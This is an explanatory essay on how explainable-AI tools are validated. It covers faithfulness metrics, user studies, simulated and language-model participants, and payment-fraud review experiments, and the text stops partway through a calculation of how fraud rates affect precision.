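# Testing AI Explanation Systems: From Simulation to Field Trials

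## What it means to validate an explanation system

An explanation system is software that gives people a reason for an AI model's output. Many current models compute their outputs in ways too complicated for people to follow directly, so researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build tools that describe, after the fact, what drove a particular result. A bank might use one with a credit model, or a hospital with a diagnostic model. Validating such a tool means gathering evidence that it does what its makers claim, which varies from tool to tool.

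Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's chance of default at 24%, and the bank refuses anyone above 20%. One system could explain the refusal by feature attribution, using a common method such as SHAP or LIME to give each input a weight for its contribution to the output. Starting from an average applicant's 13%, it might add 9 percentage points for card debt and 5 for a short time in the current job, then subtract 3 for income. Another system could offer a counterfactual, which is a change to the inputs that would have changed the result. For example, the score would have been 19% if the applicant had £3,000 less card debt. A language model could instead write a sentence saying that the applicant's borrowing is high relative to income.

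All of these could be accurate at once, and they suit different people. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) draws on more than a hundred policy projects to list who uses explanations: developers looking for bugs, officials deciding whether to adopt a model, front-line staff deciding whether and how to act on a prediction, and affected people who want to appeal or do better next time. In the bank, a developer might notice from the weights that the model relies on a variable it should never have had. The loan officer wants to know whether this particular score is wrong, and the applicant needs information they can act on.

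### Faithful, understood, useful

"Our explanations work" can mean that an explanation is faithful, meaning it accurately reflects what the model computed. It can also mean that people understand the explanation and form a correct idea of how the model behaves, or that they make better decisions with it. Evidence for any one of these claims is weak evidence for the other two.

Faithfulness concerns only the explanation and the model, so a computer can test it. The counterfactual is easy to test by entering the lower debt, rerunning the model and seeing whether the score falls below 20%. Feature weights are harder to test. Perturbation metrics alter the inputs in order of their claimed importance and check whether the output changes accordingly, while localisation metrics use synthetic data with a known cause and measure how far the explanation overlaps with it. *Does Explanation Correctness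 Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two kinds of metric can give conflicting results for the same explanation. Asking users would not resolve the conflict, because they cannot see the computation, and a written reason may be fluent and sensible but unrelated to the arithmetic behind the refusal. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) therefore proposes mainly algorithmic tests for the mechanism that generates explanations, and user studies for the way a system presents them.

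A faithful explanation can still be useless. Amarasinghe and colleagues contrast advising an applicant to reduce their debt with advising them to reduce their age by ten years. The advice about age might be true of the model, and the applicant might understand it fully, but they could not act on it.

Few studies have directly tested whether faithful explanations help people understand an AI. The experiment by Baer and colleagues is useful because it controls faithfulness exactly. They showed 200 people curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. There was no AI; the researchers fixed the answers in advance, so they knew the true explanation. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve held a planted peak or valley, and the rest of the curve fluctuated enough to hide it. Some participants saw a heatmap that marked this stretch correctly. For others, the researchers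 shifted the marked area sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the correct stretch. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new curves, where guessing would get half of them right.

With the fully correct heatmap, participants got 69.0% right on average. They got 62.5% at 85% overlap, 54.4% at 70%, and 52.5% at 55%. Accuracy clearly fell between full correctness and 70%, but the comparison between full correctness and 85% was inconclusive. There was no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%, so a developer who raised a method's overlap from 55% to 70% would have improved the metric but helped these users little or not at all. Even with the fully correct heatmap, many people stayed near chance, and only 14 of the 51 who saw it could name the right pattern afterwards. The task was artificial (unlabelled curves, online participants,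 about twelve minutes of work), so the exact threshold can't be assumed to hold for credit scoring. But the results show that a method can score better on faithfulness without improving users' understanding.

Understanding a model, in turn, does not guarantee better decisions. A loan officer could learn to predict every refusal the model makes and still not know which ones are mistakes. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a systematic review of 68 user studies of saliency maps (heatmaps laid over images), found that benefits were less common in tasks about the image than in tasks about the AI. Null effects and even drops in performance were "quite common". Reading an X-ray is a task about the image, as is the work of most people these heatmaps are meant to help.

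### The levels of evidence

Some tests of explanations are much closer to real use than others. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed the taxonomy that later evaluation papers still use. Functionally-grounded evaluation scores explanations against a formal definition of quality, without involving people. Human-grounded evaluation tests them with people on simplified tasks, and application-grounded evaluation tests them with people doing all or part of the real task. Dividing these types further into six levels makes studies easier to compare, and the table applies those levels to the loan refusal.

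| Level of evidence | A test of the loan explanation | What a good result can show | What it cannot show | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual argument | The developer argues that a short list of reasons is easy to follow | The design has a rationale | Any measured effect | None |
| Computed metrics | Software alters the debt figure and checks the score against the weights | Faithfulness, as the metric defines it | That anyone understands or benefits | Functionally-grounded |
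| Simulated users | A program plays the loan officer, with and without the explanation | The explanation carries information that could help a user who behaves like the program | That people behave like the program | Functionally-grounded |
| People on proxy tasks | Volunteers guess which applications the model will reject | People can extract something from the explanation | That loan officers decide better | Human-grounded |
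| Professionals on recorded cases | Loan officers decide past applications again | An effect on expert judgement under study conditions | Effects of workload, consequences and long habit | Application-grounded |
| Live use | The bank gives the explanation to some officers and withholds it from others | An effect on actual lending in that bank | The same effect elsewhere | Application-grounded |

Conceptual argument falls outside the taxonomy, though Doshi-Velez and Kim are fairly sympathetic to it. They write that much early work rested on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and they grant that such claims look reasonable because they are. But argument alone cannot settle which of two reasonable designs is easier to follow, such as a model that uses few inputs or one based on a few typical cases.

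Doshi-Velez and Kim consider computed metrics most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of explanation, so that the metric only has to compare versions of something known to help. They also allow metrics for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. Tests with simulated users have a similar limitation, since the result depends on the behaviour the programmer gave those users. Such tests can easily rule out an explanation that carries no useful information, but they are a poor way to confirm that people will use the information in an explanation.

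A proxy task is a simplified task that stands in for the real one. Participants may pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or work out which change to the input would alter the output. Picking the better explanation measures preference, which is far removed from making lending decisions. Baer and colleagues used the prediction task, known as forward simulation. They defend it as a minimal requirement, arguing that an explanation that cannot support prediction in a controlled setting is unlikely to improve decisions in practice. On that view, a developer learns more from a failure on a proxy task than from a success. That seems mostly right, though a loan officer might notice one absurd reason in an explanation and correctly overrule the score without being able to predict the model's output.

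The taxonomy groups recorded cases with live use, but there is good reason to separate them. Recorded cases let researchers repeat the same decision under different conditions with no risk to customers, but the officer knows that the answer has no consequences. Lending records are also skewed, because a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it accepted them. A field test takes place in live work, with the usual workers, cases, pressures and consequences, so it avoids the artificial setting but gives researchers much less control. Neither kind of test replaces the cheaper ones, because better decisions don't prove that the explanation was faithful.

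### With and without the explanation

A study can use real professionals and still fail to test the explanation. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, take from their 2020 paper four requirements for a test of real-world usefulness:

1. Participants do the real task, and the measure of success reflects what the organisation wants from it.
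2. The data come from the application itself, with its complications left in.
3. The participants are people with domain expertise who do this work in reality.
4. The inference is sound, with enough cases, suitable hypotheses and comparison groups, and an analysis that accounts for uncertainty.

Counting correct decisions would usually fail the requirement about the task. A bad loan of £20,000 and a lost good customer cost a bank different amounts, but accuracy treats the two errors alike. The paper argues that existing evaluations each break at least one requirement. This can change the result. In the paper's rerun of an earlier fraud-review experiment under more realistic conditions, the apparent benefit of explanations disappeared.

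An otherwise careful study can go wrong in its choice of comparison groups. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Lundberg and colleagues in which five anaesthetists judged, from recorded surgical data, the risk that a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. The anaesthetists did better with a system that showed both a prediction and a SHAP explanation than they did unaided. The experiment had no arm with the prediction alone, so the prediction may account for all of the improvement.

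The arithmetic is simple. Write *D* for the quality of decisions that people make from the case data alone, *M* for the quality once they also see the model's output, and *E* for the quality once they see the output and the explanation. Then

*E* − *D* = (*M* − *D*) + (*E* − *M*).

The difference *M* − *D* is the value of the model. *E* − *M* is the incremental value of the explanation, the change in results from adding it to an output that people already see. Suppose loan officers get 70 applications in 100 right on their own (*D*), 80 with the risk score (*M*), and 78 with the score and an explanation (*E*). The complete system beats unaided officers by 8, but adding the explanation lowers the result by 2. A study that measured only *D* and *E* would show the improvement of 8 but not the loss of 2.

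In some settings, officers may ignore a bare score and use the model only when it comes with an explanation. *M* would then be close to *D*, and *E* would be well above both, so comparing results with and without the explanation would reveal the effect. The same method works for other users. If the purpose is to help refused applicants, the outcome becomes successful appeals or later approvals, and the comparison is between applicants who receive the reason and those who receive only the decision. Satisfaction is a riskier outcome because, as *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) suggests, almost any explanation that is not obviously false may raise it compared with no explanation. This is why researchers use placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no relevant information.

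### How often researchers test explanations on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues worked with a librarian to search titles and abstracts in the Scopus database. They found 18,254 papers with keywords for explainable AI, but only 253 of these also contained a term for human evaluation, such as "user interview". The team read those 253 papers and set 16 aside as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 included some form of test of their explanations on people.

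The 128 papers are 0.7% of the 18,254 and 54% of the 237. Neither percentage measures how often researchers who propose an explanation system test it on people. The group of 18,254 is too broad because it includes papers that don't need a user study, such as work that uses explanations for scientific discovery, though Suh and colleagues think these are a small minority. The search terms would also match a policy essay on "AI transparency". The group of 237 is too narrow because the search selected those papers for mentioning human evaluation.

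The numerator is also unreliable because the search terms were narrow. An abstract counted as mentioning human evaluation only if "human", "user" or a close variant came just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" is not on the list, so a paper whose abstract reports a "user study" but uses none of the listed phrases is counted in the headline share as having no human evidence. Nora Smith, one of the team, concedes in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* that the yes-or-no question "gets messy real fast". Suh and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%.

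Other counts suggest that "under 1%" is much too low. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) examined 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 11% had user studies. An earlier survey of 300 papers by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, put the share at about one in five. A fairer estimate for machine-learning conferences is between a tenth and a fifth, which is still low for a field whose product is meant for people. The share is higher in human–computer interaction.

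Many of the existing studies are weak. Of the 128 papers that passed the test of Suh and colleagues, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked little more than whether participants found the output explainable. Pičulin and colleagues report that most user studies lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations, and that most bear little resemblance to real users and contexts of use. Without the baseline *M*, a study cannot report incremental value, *E* − *M*.

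Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 77% of the papers they reviewed introduce new methods and 56% claim to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally define what the explanation is supposed to achieve. These numbers are rough, because a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the papers and answered the questions, and it agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of just 25 answers. The researchers conclude that the field has been building methods before settling what the methods are for. Deep learning also succeeded ahead of its theory, but they argue that it had a clear signal of progress in predictive accuracy, and explainable AI has no equivalent. They propose that researchers treat a property such as stability or sparsity as a hypothesis, and use it as a metric for a given task only after a study with people has shown that it matters for that task. The results on misplaced heatmaps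 give that proposal some support.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Twenty-six said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, but 15 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and only four had run a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. A tool can help people who have never tested it, but with so few checks, these reports are not enough to establish whether the methods helped or only seemed to.

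## Simulated users in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so a typical study compares only a few explanation methods, which researchers often pick because they are popular. A bank with a dozen candidate explanations for its loan model could not test them all on its loan officers. A program that simulates the officers could test them all cheaply, but the results would be useful only if they predicted how the real officers would perform.

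### Training an agent on the correct answers

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced a general method for this, called SimEvals. It would work as follows for the loan model.

1. The researcher chooses a use case, which is a question that the user must answer and that has a known correct answer. It could be whether the predicted risk would rise if an applicant's card debt rose. Rerunning the model with a higher debt gives the answer.
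2. The researcher encodes what a participant would see. An application with 20 fields becomes a row of 20 numbers, and a feature attribution adds 20 weights. Each explanation method gets its own set of rows, and one more set leaves the explanation out.
3. For each set, the researcher trains a machine-learning model (the agent) to predict the correct answer from the row. This stands in for the practice rounds that human participants go through.
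4. Each agent answers questions about new applications, and the researcher compares their accuracy.

If the agent with LIME weights gets 99% right and the agent with no explanation gets 60%, the weights must contain information about the answer that is hard to extract from the application alone.

Chen and colleagues tried three use cases. The first was forward simulation, using human results from an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal. The second was the counterfactual question from the loan example, whether the output rises when one input rises. In the third, the user had to detect a data bug in which the training data replaced some high earners' real ages with the average, 38. For each of the last two, Chen and colleagues recruited 80 online workers, 20 per condition, who answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions. The table gives the agents' accuracy in the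 largest version of each simulation. The Anchors method explains a prediction with an if–then rule, and a GAM is a model simple enough for users to read the effect of each input directly.

| Use case | Information shown | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual question | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
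| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Data bug | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

When the agent did much better with one method than with the others, people did better with it too. The best method depended on the question. LIME was far ahead on the counterfactual question but well behind SHAP on the data bug. One reason is that a positive SHAP weight means the input raised this prediction, but increasing the input further might not raise it more. LIME fits a simple approximation to the model around the case being explained, so its weights are a better guide to how changing an input would affect the prediction.

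The agent's and people's absolute scores were much less alike. With LIME, the agent answered 99.7% of the counterfactual questions correctly and people answered 69.4%. The agent's accuracy shows that a learning algorithm can use the information in the explanations, but a person still has to notice it, work out what it means for the question and apply it every time. Scores varied more among people who saw LIME than among the other participants, and Chen and colleagues think this is because many, but not all, of the LIME group learned to use it. They warn against treating an agent's accuracy as a measure of usefulness to people, and against relying on small differences between agents.

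SimEvals are also badly suited to predicting harm. An agent trained on correct answers learns to disregard misleading inputs, so adding an explanation will rarely make it much worse, but people may not disregard a misleading explanation. On the counterfactual question, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did about 7 percentage points worse. With 20 people in each group, that drop was not statistically significant and may be noise, but if it was real, the simulation was wrong about the direction of SHAP's effect.

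### The check against fraud analysts

Those were simplified tasks for online workers. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied SimEvals to payment fraud and compared the results with those of professional analysts in the fraud-review experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues. Every transaction had 112 fields and came with a fraud model's score. In three conditions, the analysts also saw the six fields ranked most important by LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for tree-based models) or TreeInterpreter, a similar method. Martin and colleagues trained each agent on 1,000 transactions and tested it on 500 others. The outcome was the percentage of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, so lower is better. The brackets give 90% confidence intervals.

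| Shown with the transaction | Loss, simulation | Loss, analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 9.7% (4.7–12.7) | 9.2% (6.8–11.2) |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 7.1% (5.4–8.7) | 10.0% (8.1–11.9) |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 8.1% (5.2–10.5) | 9.7% (7.8–11.6) |
| Score and LIME | 10.3% (6.1–13.1) | 11.6% (8.7–14.5) |

Neither the simulation nor the analysts showed a statistically significant benefit from any explanation. Martin and colleagues take this as initial evidence in favour of running SimEvals before a study with people.

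The simulator's agreement with the analysts that there was no difference is very weak evidence that the simulator works. A worthless simulator that reports "no difference" whatever the input would also have matched the analysts. A good simulator with the usual 5% rate of false alarms would match them slightly less often, so the agreement gives no reason to prefer the good simulator to the worthless one. At most, it suggests that the simulator doesn't regularly find benefits where there are none.

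The estimates agree less well than the conclusions. The loss with TreeInterpreter was 27% lower than with the score alone in the simulation, but 9% higher for the analysts. The samples were too small to establish either difference, and Martin and colleagues acknowledge the limited statistical power. LIME did come last both in the simulation and with the analysts, which is mildly encouraging.

The agents may also not have used the explanations at all. Martin and colleagues checked whether the agents were just copying the fraud model's score. The agents with explanations lost 26% to 37% less revenue than the fraud model alone, so they were not just copying. But the agent without an explanation also lost 27% less, so the improvement could have come entirely from the transaction details.

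The simulation was poor at matching analysts' decisions on single transactions. Martin and colleagues tested how well it could separate the transactions that analysts called fraud from those they passed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.73 with TreeInterpreter, 0.68 with LIME and 0.73 with TreeSHAP. The fraud model's score, which the analysts could already see, did about as well (0.73, 0.70 and 0.70). So even if the simulation had been right about the average, it would have been little help in finding the cases where an explanation misleads an analyst.

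### Building human limits into the simulation

SimEvals can show that LIME beats SHAP on some task without showing why, which makes it hard to apply the result to other tasks. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* by simulating explanations with chosen properties and giving the simulated user some human limitations. Their framework, XAIsim2real, has six components: the properties under test, the user's task, the simulated user, the AI function that needs explaining, a procedure for producing explanations with the chosen properties, and a validation study with people.

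They studied three properties of feature weights. Sparsity is the number of weights that aren't zero, where fewer is sparser. Faithfulness is how closely the inputs, multiplied by their weights and added up, reproduce the AI's output for cases near the one in question. Robustness is how little the weights change between similar cases. If *w* and *w′* are the weights for inputs *x* and *x′*, a robust explanation keeps the ratio

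‖*w* − *w′*‖ / ‖*x* − *x′*‖

small for every *x′* within a set distance of *x*.

Faithfulness and robustness can conflict. Suppose risk rises with debt overall, but with many small ups and downs. A faithful explanation follows these local changes, so its weights keep changing, while a robust one reflects the general trend and gets the local detail wrong.

The simulated user was a decision tree that could ask at most two questions in a row, on the assumption that people would struggle to learn deeper logic in one session. It read numbers rounded to one significant figure. In a second version, meant to represent someone with limited mental capacity to spare, it used only the two largest weights when adding up an explanation. It faced three tasks:

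- In the forbidden-features task, it had to decide whether the AI had used an input it should not have used, as a compliance officer might check for gender in a loan decision.
- In the counterfactual task, it had to say whether the output would go up or down after a change to one input.
- In forward simulation, it had to predict the output.

In the simulations, faithful explanations worked best for the forbidden-features task, because a small but real dependence on the forbidden input shows up only in an accurate explanation. Robust explanations worked best for the counterfactual task, where the general trend was the better guide. For forward simulation, faithful and sparse explanations worked equally well, except that sparse ones were better when the user could process only two weights.

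Nofshin and colleagues settled on these hypotheses before testing them on people. Participants treated imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on medical knowledge, and the explanations appeared as advice from an "alien researcher". After 10 practice cases, participants answered 30 test questions, with time pressure in one condition. The study recruited 287 people, but only 156 passed the comprehension checks, leaving a median of 10 per condition.

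The simulations produced 17 predictions of the form "people will do better with one type of explanation than with another". Seven held among all participants, and no prediction was significantly reversed. All three predictions about forbidden features held, but none of the five about forward simulation under time pressure reached significance. Among the top half of performers in each condition, 13 of the 17 held.

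It makes sense that the simulated user matched top performers better, because it always learns some strategy from its practice cases and so resembles the people who worked out what to do. In one condition, some people scored close to 30 out of 30 while others scored around 15, about what guessing would give. However, the researchers decided to look at the top half after seeing this pattern. Keeping only the best five or so people in each group also narrows the spread of scores, making differences look more certain than they are. The figure of 13 out of 17 is therefore generous, while 7 out of 17 may be too low because groups of ten can easily miss a real effect.

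The study was also designed to favour agreement. Nofshin and colleagues selected conditions where the simulation had shown clear differences, and the simulated user had answered many of the test questions correctly only with the best explanation. This is a sensible way to look for an effect with few participants, but it doesn't show how often the simulation would be right about an arbitrary task. Every participant received some explanation, so the study could not measure incremental value.

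In at least one task, the simulation seems to have been right for the wrong reason. People given robust explanations did well on the counterfactual questions partly by ignoring the explanations and working out the rules from the practice cases. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that explanations are easier to ignore when they barely change. A developer who concluded that users were learning from the robust weights would have been mistaken.

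### Language models as participants

A decision tree knows nothing about loans or language and has to learn every task from scratch, but a large language model can read the same instructions as a human participant and brings background knowledge to the task. It is also cheap. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7.

One study used a language model as a simulated user to compare concept explanations, which describe a text classifier's internal calculations in terms of broader themes, each with a few typical words. The classifier might sort biographies by occupation, for instance. The language model read a description of the task, in most settings with some example texts and the classifier's answers, and then predicted the classifier's answers for new texts. Explanations could accompany the description and the examples but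 never the new texts, where they might have given the answer away. Of the five methods for finding concepts, non-negative matrix factorisation came first overall. Two others ranked below giving no explanation, so this kind of simulated user, unlike a trained agent, can do worse with an explanation than without one.

Explanations made no detectable difference when the classes had their real names, such as "surgeon", apparently because GPT-4o-mini could use its background knowledge to work out the occupation from the biography without them. Explanations clearly helped only after the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", but most users would not encounter a classifier with such labels.

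The methods ranked in much the same order with two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 as with GPT-4o-mini, so the ranking doesn't depend on one language model. But all three models could differ from people in the same way. Poché and colleagues say there is "no actual proof" that human participants would produce a similar ranking.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of a model's forecasts of one household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the model's SHAP weights into short texts. An earlier study had rated texts of this kind above 4 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also played the simulated readers, who always saw the forecast and its inputs. The five experiments, with 2,730 judgments in total, compared readers with and without the text.

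| Reader's task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, with a placebo condition | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo: 45.8%) |
| Predict how the forecast would respond to a changed input | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after five worked examples, with or without texts | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Detect forecasts based on corrupted inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

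None of the differences in the first four experiments was statistically significant. The texts may still have been useful, since they were slightly ahead in three of them and the margins of error were wide. In the fourth experiment, the data were compatible with anything from a 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer to more than a fourfold rise.

The fifth experiment gave a clearer result. The researchers altered the record of recent electricity use so that it was too low for a cold week or too high for a warm one, then asked whether the resulting forecast was reliable. Readers detected half as many of the bad forecasts when they had the text. They also became slightly more likely to call a good forecast reliable (98.3%, up from 95.0%), so the text seems to have made them more accepting in general. The texts described the corrupted figures as if nothing were wrong. A loan officer could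 face the same problem if someone mistyped an applicant's income and the explanation fluently explained why such a low income was risky.

The second experiment used a text about a different week as a placebo. Readers' average confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.81 with no text, 3.95 with the correct text and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence regardless of its content. The results give this some support, but the increases were small, and the one for the placebo narrowly missed statistical significance.

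No people took part in this work. Lukassen and colleagues think humans may be even more susceptible to fluent writing, which is plausible but untested here. Their results are best treated as predictions about people, and the halved detection rate is specific enough to be worth testing on them.

### Simulated and real people on the same tasks

Other researchers have compared language models with real people, though on tasks that did not involve explanations. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied AI customer service agents, which handle requests such as returning an order. Developers commonly test these agents on simulated customers. The same agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, so changing only the simulated customer changed the agent's score by about 9 percentage points.

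The researchers then gave people 18 of the tasks, chosen to range evenly from those where simulated customers never succeeded to those where they always did, which makes the simulated average 50%. Participants in the United States succeeded 45.2% of the time. The averages are close, but at a given level of difficulty the two success rates differed by 15.1 percentage points on average. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated customers had always failed, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated customers had succeeded 60% of the time. The first gap is probably overstated, because the researchers picked the tasks on the basis of five simulated runs each. With more attempts, simulated customers would have succeeded at some of the tasks they had always failed, but that cannot easily explain the second gap.

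The simulation also represented some people better than others. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A bank that relied on simulated officers or applicants could have the same problem and miss it by looking only at the overall average.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. They then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant from a profile. The simulation reproduced the overall ranking of the four versions, but it matched individual participants' judgments far less well than people match their own. The simulated participants also raised different topics, were much more alike than the real participants, and were more influenced by an answer's position on the screen.

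An overall ranking is enough for some purposes, such as choosing which of four explanation designs does best on average. But a bank that wants to know whether an explanation will make officers accept particular wrong scores needs accurate predictions for individual cases, and simulation was weakest at these in both this study and the fraud check.

A subtler problem affects experiments that compare two conditions. Randomisation works because it gives both conditions the same kinds of people. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that using the same description of a simulated user in both conditions does not guarantee this. A prompt such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves almost everything about the person open, and the language model fills in the rest from context. If a health coach talks to him in technical terms, the model may play a serious athlete, whereas general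 advice may produce someone less active. The two conditions then differ in the user as well as the coach.

The same could happen with explanations. A language model shown a list of SHAP weights might begin to play a loan officer with statistical training, and any improvement could come from the imagined training. Lin and colleagues propose asking the simulated person about traits that the experiment could not have changed. Suppose 60% of simulated officers claim statistical training when they see the weights, and 40% when they don't. For a yes-or-no trait, their measure of drift is the difference between the two proportions, here 0.2. Small samples will show some difference by chance, but a large difference means the two groups are not comparable. Writing the relevant traits into the initial description can reduce the bias, although adding less relevant ones sometimes increases it.

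### What would validate a simulator

Simulation is most useful for discarding weak candidates. A bank with a dozen candidates could reasonably use it to drop the worst eight. This carries some risk of losing a good one, because the agent may be a poor learner and the officer may know things that are not in the data.

Simulation can also help researchers plan the test with people. In the data-bug task of Chen and colleagues, the agent with SHAP weights was right 63.2% of the time when it saw one record per question and 100% of the time when it saw 1,000. The researchers therefore showed their human participants 1,000 records at once, as scatter plots. Martin and colleagues simulated fraud review with the score and explanation but without the 112 transaction fields. Losses hardly changed with TreeInterpreter (7.2% against 7.1%) but rose from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. This suggested that a quicker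 form of review was worth investigating for TreeInterpreter, though interviews with analysts gave it only mixed support.

Replacing people with a simulator would require much stronger evidence. Its developers would have to freeze the program, including any prompts and the exact version of the language model, and register its predictions before the human study begins. Otherwise they could too easily adjust the simulated user until it agrees with results they already know. Nofshin and colleagues came closest to this by forming their hypotheses first, but they predicted which explanation would work best, and a bank also needs to know whether an explanation is better than none.

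The test cases should therefore include explanations that help people, some that make no difference and some that do harm. With four of each, a simulator that always predicts "no difference" gets 4 out of 12 right. If all 12 made no difference, it would get a perfect score. The fraud check has the same weakness on a smaller scale. The human study has to be large enough to tell a small harm from no effect. The simulator should also beat simple alternatives, such as ranking the explanations by a faithfulness metric or asking a few experienced researchers to guess.

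The harmful cases are the hardest to find in advance, but the corrupted electricity forecasts are an obvious candidate. The simulation predicts that readers will detect half as many bad forecasts when a fluent text accompanies them. Showing people the same forecasts with and without the texts would test that prediction.

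## Explanations in payment-fraud review

At one large online retailer, a fraud model gives every card payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves the 82.1% of payments that score below 500 and declines the 3.2% that score above 617. Human analysts review those in between, plus a few that the retailer's own rules flag. They look at the addresses, the items, the customer's device and the card's history, then decide whether to approve the order.

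Payment-fraud review is well suited to testing explanations because researchers have records of which past orders were fraudulent and can roughly estimate what a wrong decision costs. Three studies, published in 2021, 2024 and 2026, tested explanations in this setting, and all three involved researchers from Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. The 2021 and 2024 studies used the same retailer and the same three analysts, so comparing them can show what happened when the experiment became more like the analysts' real work.

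### The 2021 experiment

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave the analysts 1,300 past orders from the review band. The analysts first judged 200 orders from the transaction details alone, then 200 with the model's score as well. In the last stage, they also saw an explanation from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter, with 300 orders for each method. Every explanation listed the six inputs that contributed most to the score, with red for those that raised it and green for those that lowered it. All three methods used the same format, so any difference between them had to come from the content.

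The researchers picked the orders so that half were fraudulent, and they measured quality mainly by accuracy. In the table, a false alarm is a legitimate order that the analyst declined.

| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy | Fraud caught | False alarms | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
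| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy. The incremental value of explanations was 5 to 9 percentage points (last four rows), but this success is somewhat limited because the analysts were most accurate with no model at all (top row).

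The apparent benefit was also weaker than later described. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the 2021 experiment attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but in the original paper, Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. They had chosen groups of 300 to detect differences of about 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of 5 to 9 points, and a gain of that size could also have been due to chance.

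The score-only stage seems to have been unusually noisy. All three analysts reviewed about an eighth of the orders in each stage, to test whether they agreed. With details only, their agreement was moderate (0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). With the score, it fell to −0.02, no better than chance, though on only about 25 orders.

### What the fraud rate does to the results

About 15% of orders in the real review band are fraudulent. Raising that share to 50% in a study gives researchers more frauds to examine, but the results then describe performance at a much higher fraud rate than reviewers actually face.

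Take an analyst who catches 49.3% of fraud and raises false alarms on 12% of legitimate orders, which are the rates with the score alone in the 2024 experiment. Precision is the share of declined orders that really are fraudulent. If *p* is the share of fraud among all orders, *r* the share of fraud caught and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Among 1,000 orders with 500 frauds, the analyst declines about 247 frauds and 60 legitimate orders, so precision is about 80%. In a realistic set of 1,000 orders with 150 frauds, the analyst, with the same error rates, declines 74 frauds and 102 legitimate orders, so precision is 42% and most of the declined customers are honest.

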